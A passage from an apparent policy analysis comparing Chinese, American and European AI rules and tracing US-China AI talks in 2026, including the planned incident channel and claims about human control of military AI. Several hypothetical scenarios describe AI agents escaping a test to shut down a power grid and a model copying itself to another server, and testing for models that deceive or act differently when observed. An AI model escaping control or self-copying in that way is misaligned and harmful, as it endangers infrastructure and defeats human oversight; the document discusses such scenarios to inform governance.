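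| Loss of control | Advisory framework and guidelines | Binding duty to assess and reduce the risk | Published plans and incident reports in California; voluntary federal accord |

The rules have converged most on fake media. China and California both require hidden labels that give the provider's name and an identifying number. But they treat the fakes themselves differently. In China, spreading a political rumour is an offence that the police pursue, and the label helps them trace its source. In the United States, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes in 2025 because it violated freedom of speech.

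Beijing and Sacramento have similar priorities on protecting children. Officials in both capitals saw young people growing attached to chatbots and chose nearly the same remedy, without needing each other's agreement. Both would give up very little by adopting a shared standard.

There is no common ground on political speech. The China Media Project examined sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the Chinese standard, and found that they treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. It then asked three Chinese models for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's suggested some. The project asked only a handful of questions, and the models are now old, but the results fit the much larger experiment by Pan and Xu. The AI Act would not stop a company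 from offering the same answers in the EU, so European users of Chinese models may get some of China's censorship too.

(Washington isn't wholly indifferent to what chatbots say about politics. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order affects government contracts, not what the public may read, but a company that wants those contracts has a reason to adjust its model.)

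Similar wording and matching thresholds can make the governments look closer than they are. Brussels promotes "human-centric" AI and Beijing "people-centred" AI, but the European phrase refers to the rights of individuals, including their rights against the state, whereas in Chinese official usage "the people" are a collective for whom the Party acts. California's frontier law and China's draft export rules both start at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, but Californian legislators wanted warning of catastrophes, while the Chinese ministry wants control over which technology leaves the country.

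Beijing, Washington and Brussels have similar concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. China's advisory Governance Framework describes much the same dangers as European and Californian law, but the governments differ in how much they require companies to do. If Beijing turned that framework into binding tests, its rules on frontier models would be closer to Europe's than Washington's are.

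### Does China regulate AI more strictly than the United States?

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States does. A company needs the CAC's approval to release one in China but needs no approval in the United States. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation that compares policy documents from 2017 to 2024, also found that the Chinese ones put the most weight on binding legislation, which made up 37.9 percent of their references to regulatory approaches. But a count of references cannot show how strict a law is or whether anyone enforces it. The American documents also included a Biden executive order on AI that Trump has since revoked.

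China has no equivalent of the plans that California requires from large developers for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. A developer breaks California law if it ignores its own plan, and the law also covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

American companies also face lawsuits. OpenAI is the target of a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball writes that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as an excuse for the company. Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits come after the harm, and nobody knows yet how judges will treat an AI agent's actions, but the payouts could be far larger than a Chinese fine.

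American companies rarely face government orders that give no reasons, but the Chinese authorities undid Meta's purchase of Manus with a one-line order, under rules that are not specific to AI. Anyone who compares only the two countries' AI rules will underestimate the Chinese state's power over companies, and will probably overestimate how much of that power it uses for safety.

### Does regulation cost the West its lead?

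The United States leads in AI, followed by China and then Europe, an order that doesn't follow the strictness of their rules. American companies are still ahead eleven months after California's frontier law took effect and four months after Brussels gained the power to fine them. China has the strictest checks before launch and is in second place, held back mostly by a shortage of chips. European companies were well behind before the AI Act existed.

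This is weaker evidence for regulation than it may appear. The rules are new, Brussels has barely used its powers, and California mainly requires large companies to write down and publish what several of them already did. The same ranking is also consistent with the view that light federal regulation helped American companies get ahead. Too much else differs between the three, above all money and chips, for the comparison to show what effect regulation had.

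Some rules can be burdensome, as the guarantee of accuracy that China dropped in 2023 would have been. European governments postponed their rules for high-risk AI partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Both cases are evidence against rules that nobody can follow, but they are little evidence against a duty to test for dangerous abilities.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the argument more directly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rivals. He grants for the sake of argument that the rivalry is real and asks whether the sacrifice would help to win it. He argues that it would help only if an advantage gained through speed lasted, rules slowed innovation considerably, and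 being ahead without safeguards made the country safer.

Abiri's case against the first point relied on the gap between American and Chinese models, which had shrunk from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The gap has since widened again, which weakens his case. Still, a safety rule that delayed American companies by a few weeks would leave most of their usual lead intact.

On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and compares AI with cars, where environmental standards encouraged the rise of Tesla and BYD. The rise in registered chatbots after China's 2023 rules gives his argument some support. But as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that loses a year to a new standard can usually catch up, but an AI developer may not be able to if its rivals' models are already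 helping to build their successors.

His third point is the hardest to answer. Models that escape control, or that help people make biological weapons or attack power grids, endanger the country that builds them as well as its rivals. Being first doesn't remove these dangers, and hurrying makes them more likely. A defender of speed could reply that it is still better for the United States to face them first than for China to. That would justify staying ahead, but not skipping the tests that might reveal the dangers.

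Abiri also thinks the argument survives because it suits companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who like a simple story about an enemy. There is some evidence for this in Washington. In 2025, while federal officials were deciding how far to regulate companies like OpenAI, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million that year to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not prove that the donations bought a policy or that the company's fears were insincere. Americans seem less convinced of the need for speed. In a September 2026 poll, 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

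People who want fewer AI rules in either country can point to the other's speed as a reason to go faster. Zhang Linghan made this argument for looser rules in China in 2023. An American company can cite Chinese ambitions to oppose a testing law in Congress, and a Chinese company can cite an accord with no penalties to resist a CAC proposal to test for loss of control.

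## What has Beijing proposed, and what has it agreed with Washington?

Beijing has proposed far more on AI governance than it has agreed with Washington. Since 2023 it has offered other countries a set of principles, an action plan and a new international organisation. The two governments have only a dialogue on AI, a promised direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents and, if the American account is right, an understanding that people must take part in military decisions.

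### Beijing's proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, and Britain's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park was two weeks away. Much of the Initiative is uncontroversial, such as its calls for governments to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their risk and protect personal data. The more pointed provisions state that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, that foreign providers must obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to meddle in another country's politics. Beijing also objected to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and sanctions that disrupt the supply of AI, and it wanted the United Nations to discuss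 setting up an international body to govern the technology.

China took part of this programme to the UN General Assembly, which in July 2024 adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills. The United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors, and China had backed an American resolution on safe AI that March. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, which probably made it easier for each country to support the other's.

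In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after Trump published his own plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan has thirteen parts, most of them about spreading AI through better data centres, open-source software, common standards and use in public services. In the part on safety, Beijing asks governments to test AI by level of risk, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The incident channel of 2026 is meant to do something similar between China and the United States.

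Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). That is far fewer than the 140 co-sponsors of 2024, although a partnership requires more of a government than co-sponsorship does. The partnerships are also weak evidence of how much authority these governments would give an organisation based in Shanghai, since some may mainly want cheap models and training.

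Xi gave the keynote at that conference himself, having left it to Li the year before. Because Xi's statements carry more authority than anyone else's, his speech raised the standing of the whole programme. Besides open source and human control, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. Most of this was already in the 2023 and 2025 texts.

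### Whose interests do these proposals serve?

Chinese officials repeatedly make four demands: respect for sovereignty, access to AI for poorer countries, a central role for the UN, and an end to what they call "overstretching" national security.

Sovereignty here means that each government may regulate AI as it likes. This protects Beijing's censorship, because the CAC's tests could breach a global standard on what chatbots may discuss. Many other governments like the principle too, including democracies that don't want Washington or Brussels to write their rules. But it makes verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) harder, because inspectors have to look inside the other side's data centres.

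The demand for access probably has the widest appeal. A health ministry that cannot afford an American service can download a Chinese model for free, and may get Chinese help with running it. Chinese companies gain users, and perhaps customers for their cloud services, while Chinese diplomats gain goodwill they can use at the UN. Beijing's draft export rules of October 2026 are slightly at odds with this push for access, even though they treat open-source releases leniently.

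Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and China has more support there than in the G7, the group of rich democracies that began drawing up its own AI principles in 2023. A UN role in AI governance would keep China from being left out and help small states that are rarely invited to meetings on frontier AI. It would do less for safety, at least for now, because the UN has no laboratory that can test a frontier model and cannot make the United States or China accept an inspection.

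Chinese officials' complaint about national security is the most plainly self-interested. They object that Washington treats ordinary trade as a threat, especially when it restricts chip exports. Yet Beijing used its own security review to stop Meta from buying Manus.

These proposals are good evidence that Beijing wants access to technology and a role wherever governments write rules, but weak evidence that it fears AI, because they would require China to do very little that it isn't already doing. None of them would limit training, require China to let outsiders test its models, or penalize broken promises.

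### What came of the agreements of 2023 and 2024

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but it did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It also did not join the network of AI safety institutes that the United States and its partners launched in November 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Whether a government signs such a text seems to depend at least as much on who drafted it as on how dangerous the government thinks AI is.

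The first official talks on AI between the two countries resulted from a meeting between Xi and President Biden in California, also in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on May 14, 2024, and lasted one day. American officials from the White House and the State Department raised China's misuse of AI and the risks of advanced systems. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, which complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

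Biden and Xi got further in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their readouts, so neither could easily deny it later. The promise was narrow and required little of them, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not define human control. A president who has six minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommends still makes the decision, but has little time to question the recommendation. The two leaders also did not agree on any way to check that the promise was being kept.

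Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document with a similar sentence about nuclear weapons. The document covered other subjects too, so China may have objected to other parts. But the contrast suggests that Beijing finds it easier to make such a commitment to an American president, as one great power to another, than to endorse a text organised by American allies.

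### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to a Fudan University commentary (2026). He and Xi promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and their governments said they would open a dialogue on AI. Expectations were modest. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reported few major new deals, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the visit, described the new channels for talks as an "uncertain promise".

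The talks took four months to begin. On September 20 Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs much of China's economic policy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI talks in one sentence at the end. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, with He and Bessent as the lead officials, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports. (It was the first only in that setting, because of Geneva.)

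The choice of trade officials matters because He Lifeng, who sits on the Politburo and used to head the NDRC, has much more power at home than the diplomat who went to Geneva. He and Bessent also meet often because both governments want a tariff deal, so they have regular opportunities to discuss AI. But neither man's staff tests models or watches for cyberattacks. A dispute over soybeans or rare earths could also delay the AI talks, and either side could use the talks as a bargaining chip.

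Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. On the morning of their talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from a Bloomberg report, which said he expected no steps towards guardrails. Chinese media reported Xi's position differently. According to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that they should use their respective strengths and not guard against each other. In a fuller version from Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), he also proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

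Trump's officials held talks with China on AI guardrails while he rejected guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The outcome, a dialogue and a warning line, was compatible with what he had said because neither limits what any company may build.

### The September statements side by side

Both governments published their results within hours of each other, each in its own words.

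| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI) | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
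| Armed forces | More work on military crisis communications | The same, with a memorandum to be signed soon |

The accounts match closely on substance, which is good evidence that both governments agreed to the dialogue and the channel. They differ most clearly on what to call AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, including systems well below human ability. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had agreed to use it. A spokesperson said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That reply pleased Trump without committing Chinese officials to the term, and they have continued to say "artificial intelligence".

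The difference could still cause misunderstanding, because Chinese experts such as Zeng Yi already discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. A Chinese official who reads in an American text that the two countries will manage the risks of "SI" could think it refers only to systems far in the future, when the Americans also mean this year's chatbots and agents.

China National Radio's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carried the Chinese list of eight results in full. The AI dialogue and channel are seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The military memorandum is in a separate paragraph at the end, and the list does not connect it with AI. Neither government mentions intellectual property in its points on AI, though Asia Times had expected it to be near the top of the agenda.

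Chinese commentators gave the agreement more weight than its place on the list would suggest. In *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua University, called the arrangement for reporting incidents especially important. On state radio, in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), Diao Daming of Renmin University said the two countries had the ability and the duty to manage the pace and direction of AI. Only weeks earlier, Beijing had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown. Diao also said that dialogue between the two countries would provide "twin engines" for global AI governance, a phrase that is probably frank but fits poorly with Beijing's demand for an equal voice for all countries.

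American observers were less enthusiastic. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. But it quoted Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent spoke about the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always align.

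Testing methods were new to the public agenda. In September the governments had promised only to exchange views and open a line of communication. If Chinese and American specialists compared how they check whether a model can help build a weapon or deceive its testers, each side might learn something without handing over its models. Bessent was describing American hopes, however. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, offered to expand cooperation in trade, technology and culture but said nothing as specific about AI, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

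Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were visibly friendly despite the new American chip limits. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The accounts of this meeting differ much more than those of September. The American column below draws on press reports and Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. The Chinese column draws on the official readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026).

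| Subject | American side | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People must take part in military decisions that involve AI | Xi: AI must always stay under human control |
| Guardrails | "Minimum guardrails", in one press report | Nothing |
| Cooperation on AI | The leaders discussed it with strong interest | Trump: more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" |
| Incident channel | Bessent had expected progress | Nothing |
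| Next step | Another Trump-Xi meeting at the G20 in Miami | A joint action plan for the relationship as a whole |

Chinese officials used both names for the technology in the same readout. In it, Xi speaks of the *anquan* (which could again mean safety or security) risks of "artificial intelligence", and Trump speaks of cooperation on "super intelligence". The officials kept the American term, but only in Trump's remarks.

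The evidence for the claim about guardrails is weak. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set them, but also that Trump said they had not gone into what superintelligence means. They are unlikely to have settled even minimum limits on a technology they had not defined. They may have agreed that some limits would be a good idea and left the rest to their officials.

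### Did the leaders agree on military AI?

More importantly, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

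If the leaders did agree to this, it goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But Bessent's descriptions of it differed in important ways. He spoke first of *any* military decision, then said that AI should not act on its own in *major* military actions, and later that no major operation should start without a human involved. Under the broad version, a drone that loses its radio link could not choose a target by itself, whereas under the narrow one, a general could order an attack on a port and let ten thousand drones pick their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. The narrow rule would barely restrict the system the PLA has asked for to control many aircraft at once.

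The Chinese readout doesn't mention military AI. That omission deserves some weight because the 2024 readout included the sentence on nuclear weapons, though readouts are short and Chinese officials often leave out what an American minister wants to advertise. Xi may have said only that AI must stay under human control, as he usually does, and Bessent may have taken that as a commitment about war. Or Xi may have agreed privately but preferred not to bind the PLA publicly before its commanders had worked out what the promise covers.

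Bessent's account is plausible, because such an understanding would suit the Party, which has its own reasons to dislike weapons that operate outside the chain of command. But until a Chinese official repeats the commitment, it remains an American report of what Xi said. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication would be a natural place to record it. The subject may also come up in the dialogue on nuclear risks that the two presidents and Vladimir Putin pledged when they met in Shenzhen, where they reached no new arms-control agreement.

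### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the promised round. That would explain why the readout describes no separate session. They may also have met without announcing it, although China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which officials held by video on November 13. Or the round may have been delayed. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that communication between their teams had to keep up with the leaders' own. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark would make sense if some of the work was running late.

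No results from a November round are known. There is no published list of testing methods, no joint definition of an incident and no announcement that the channel is open.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on AI, though almost everything about how it would work is still undecided. It could help prevent an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from a test in California and shut down part of the power supply in Guangdong. To Chinese officials this would look like an American attack, and they might prepare to strike back. If Washington quickly explained that the agents had escaped, that nobody had ordered the shutdown and that the company was trying to stop them, that could give Beijing a reason to wait. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue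 amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

**What counts as an incident?** The White House fact sheet has no definition, as Stan observes. The agents in the example above would surely qualify. Other cases are harder:

- Criminals download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio. The developer in Hangzhou may know nothing about it, so China has no warning to give, and the Americans would be calling to complain.
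- A model in a Shanghai laboratory copies itself to another server, and the staff stop it within an hour. This is perhaps the most useful thing the other side could learn, and the least likely to be passed on, because the report would reveal both a weakness and an ability.
- Anonymous accounts abroad use AI to spread a false story about Xi's health. Chen Yixin put such rumours first among the dangers of AI, so Beijing could well call this an *anquan* incident. In the United States it would usually be protected speech.

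The Americans' September proposal would not settle the last case, because its threshold is a threat to national security and the two governments disagree about what counts as one.

Public statements do not cover who would staff the line, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead the talks, but the people who would notice an incident work at companies, the CAC, the MSS and their American counterparts. A warning would have to pass from an engineer to a company's lawyers, then to a government office, then abroad. It is uncertain whether an American company would report an incident, because California requires such reports but the federal government does not. Chinese companies must report illegal content, which is different from reporting an escaped agent.

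No public agreement obliges a government that warns the other about escaped AI agents to share technical details or shut a model down, or obliges the government receiving the warning to refrain from retaliating. The recipient also has to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Logs from the escaped agents could help settle the matter, but they might also reveal how the model works. Agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to exchange would help more than a faster hotline. The list could include which systems the agents had reached and how to block them.

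Past crises suggest that Chinese officials might not answer a crisis channel promptly. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials by phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. One likely reason is that Chinese officials don't want to speak before the leadership has decided on a position. An AI incident may unfold in minutes, so the channel would need a Chinese official who is allowed to respond before consulting the leadership, which the Chinese system rarely permits.

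The September results are not legally binding. They are points in two separate statements, not a treaty, and they set no penalties. Neither government has published a text for the channel, and either could legally stop using it at any time.

These gaps are normal for an agreement two months old, and a weak channel is better than none. But Beijing's consent is fairly weak evidence of its motives, because a government would want such a channel whether it feared losing control of AI, mainly feared American hackers, or only wanted a friendly summit. Outsiders will learn more from how Beijing tries to define an incident. If its negotiators press to include escaped agents and dangerous capabilities, their concern probably resembles that of Western safety researchers, whereas a push to include rumours and foreign interference would show that political security comes first.

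### Two countries' talks, and rules for everyone else

The same week he discussed AI with Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, EconoTimes reports. He acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents this as a clash between the two leaders. Trump's position was also consistent with his administration's statements since the September deal. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had welcomed dialogue with China then but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and Washington had asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

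The American position therefore leaves room for a warning line between Washington and Beijing, but not for the World AI Cooperation Organization or a UN body with real powers. Beijing wants both kinds of arrangement, and it has accepted the bilateral one without giving up its global proposals. This suits Beijing quite well, because the talks confirm China's place as one of two leading AI powers, and when Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can present itself to other countries as the more cooperative of the two. Beijing also doesn't have to decide how much of its own programme it would accept if the United States agreed to it.

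Other countries benefit less from the September agreement. An escaped AI agent could just as easily hit a bank in Nairobi or a hospital in Lyon, but the agreement has no provision for notifying Kenya or France. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami, but the United States, which is hosting, has already asked that AI rules be kept off the agenda.

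## Which agreements could suit both governments, and what stands in the way?

Even without global rules, Trump and Xi could agree on more between themselves, in Miami or later. Their prospects depend on the subject, because the same Chinese motive may favour one agreement and rule out another. For example, the Party's wish to protect its rule gives it equally strong reasons to seek limits on foreign propaganda and to keep foreign inspectors out of Chinese data centres.

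These are six kinds of agreement, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Agreement | Chinese motives for it | Chinese motives against it | What Washington would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Fear of losing control; avoiding a war that starts by accident | Secrecy about weaknesses and abilities | Telling a rival when American AI goes wrong |
| Exchange of testing methods | Fear of losing control; a chance to learn from the leader | Secrecy; safety tests that overlap with censorship | Helping a rival make its models more reliable |
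| Action against criminal and terrorist misuse | Public order; protection from AI-assisted hacking | Growth, if it means fewer open-weight releases | Sharing information with Chinese security agencies |
| Human control of weapons | The Party's command of the army | Military advantage from faster weapons | Limits on its own drones that it cannot check on China's |
| Limits on information operations | Political security | The state's own covert propaganda abroad | Limits on its covert influence; pressure to restrict speech |
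| Caps on training or compute | Fear of losing control; a slower American leader | Growth, military advantage and secrecy | Giving up part of its lead; inspections at home |

### Warnings, tests and criminals

The two governments have already agreed to have an incident channel but still need to make it useful. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes a voluntary line for technical information about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by outsiders. The governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that one blames on the other. Officials would also use the line for routine messages between emergencies. This might make Chinese officials less likely to leave crisis calls unanswered, as they have habitually done, because an official who talks to the other side every month probably needs less permission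 to answer.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, proposes starting smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao points out that most knowledge of frontier models is in companies and universities, while the officials with authority to handle a crisis may not understand what has gone wrong.

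Exchanging testing methods requires the least trust. If Chinese researchers learn a better way to tell whether a model is deceiving them, China gains by using it whatever the Americans do. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the whole dialogue to work like this, as a regular exchange between specialists in which neither side makes its precautions conditional on the other's. They would exclude chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

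Some tests and safety techniques are dangerous to share, however. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen are also partly a guide to making one, and a technique that keeps an AI agent on task also makes it more useful to an army. The two sides could more safely discuss how to design tests and how to detect a model that behaves differently when observed, while keeping the sensitive questions private.

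MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva talks went wrong because American technical experts met with Chinese political officials. For the exchange to work, He Lifeng would therefore have to bring people who do the testing. Xiao notes that by September Beijing had not published its own agenda, which left the Americans to suggest most of the subjects.

Action against criminals and terrorists fits several Chinese motives and doesn't require anyone to slow down AI development. Xiao considers preventing misuse by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. For instance, the governments could name kinds of infrastructure that AI-assisted attacks must not target, or draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities.

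The two governments would soon disagree about who the criminals are. Beijing treats some Uyghur groups as terrorists, but in 2020 Washington took the best known of them, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, off one of its terrorist lists because it saw no credible evidence that the group still existed. Criminals are also hard to separate from the state. Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private hacking company, showed that it worked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Bessent said in November that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Washington therefore already regards China as part of the problem.

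Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle. Criminals can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the surest protection would be to stop publishing the strongest models. That would hurt Chinese companies much more than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to ask for it, because Beijing would see a disguised attempt to hold China back. They suggest joint research on making open models harder to misuse, a problem nobody has solved. The two governments may restrict some of these models anyway, for their own reasons. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models, and Beijing's draft export rules would let officials withhold the strongest ones.

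### A rule on weapons that nobody can check

If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, both leaders want people involved in military decisions. But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

A strict rule requiring a person to approve each strike would be awkward for both armed forces. A drone bound by it could not attack once the enemy jammed its radio link, and each side expects the other to jam. American commanders have talked of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to delay a Chinese invasion, so the United States, like the PLA, would want exceptions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike.

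Checking compliance would be even harder. The only difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which an army could change overnight. An inspector who examined the drone in peacetime would learn very little about how it would behave in a war.

A rule is most credible when each government would follow it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was true of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Even this commitment may not hold everywhere. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system and suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

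Washington and Beijing could extend their promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons to attacks that might set off a nuclear war, such as those on early-warning satellites or on the networks that carry nuclear orders. A mistake in such an attack would do far more harm than a delay, so both armed forces have reason to keep a person in charge. Human control would also let the Party keep its hold over the most dangerous decisions. The PLA would give up more by making the same promise about ordinary drones, and the Americans would have less reason to believe it.

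### Limits on propaganda

Of the six agreements, limits on information operations would do the most to reduce the danger that Chen Yixin put first in his essay. Beijing's 2023 Initiative already opposes using AI to meddle in other countries' politics. If that principle covered everyone, it would apply to a Chinese exile in California who used a chatbot to write against Xi, and to an American newspaper that used AI to translate its reports into Chinese. The US government could not stop either without violating the Constitution.

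Under a narrower agreement covering only government conduct, each side could promise not to use AI-made identities or recordings to deceive the other's public. Both have been accused of similar deception without AI. Reuters reported that the CIA used fake accounts during Trump's first term, and in 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers over a scheme that used fake accounts to harass dissidents and spread propaganda. But breaches would be hard to prove, because agencies design such operations to hide who is behind them. The MSS also tends to blame foreigners for ordinary discontent, so Beijing would probably accuse Washington of cheating even when Washington had kept its word.

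The two governments could more realistically ban fake recordings of each other's leaders and commanders during a military crisis. A convincing fake video of a general ordering an attack could start a war that neither side wants, and a government would gain little from making such a video if it expected the other to do the same.

Xiao also proposes that the two countries make their watermarks and records of origin compatible. China and California already require hidden labels on AI-generated pictures, so software that reads both kinds would help anyone trying to spot a fake. The governments would not have to agree on which opinions to allow. Washington would need to make sure the labels identified the AI provider and not the user. Otherwise, the labels could help Chinese police find people who post forbidden material.

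### Why governments that prefer restraint may still race

Caps on training or compute raise an old problem, which Jervis (1978) explored in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*: the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. If American agencies build an AI system to find holes in their own networks, Chinese officials see that it can also find holes in China's. They build one too, and the Americans feel less safe than before.

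An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an agreement. Washington and Beijing each choose whether to restrain their most powerful AI or race ahead, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and Washington's result comes first.

| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Washington races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

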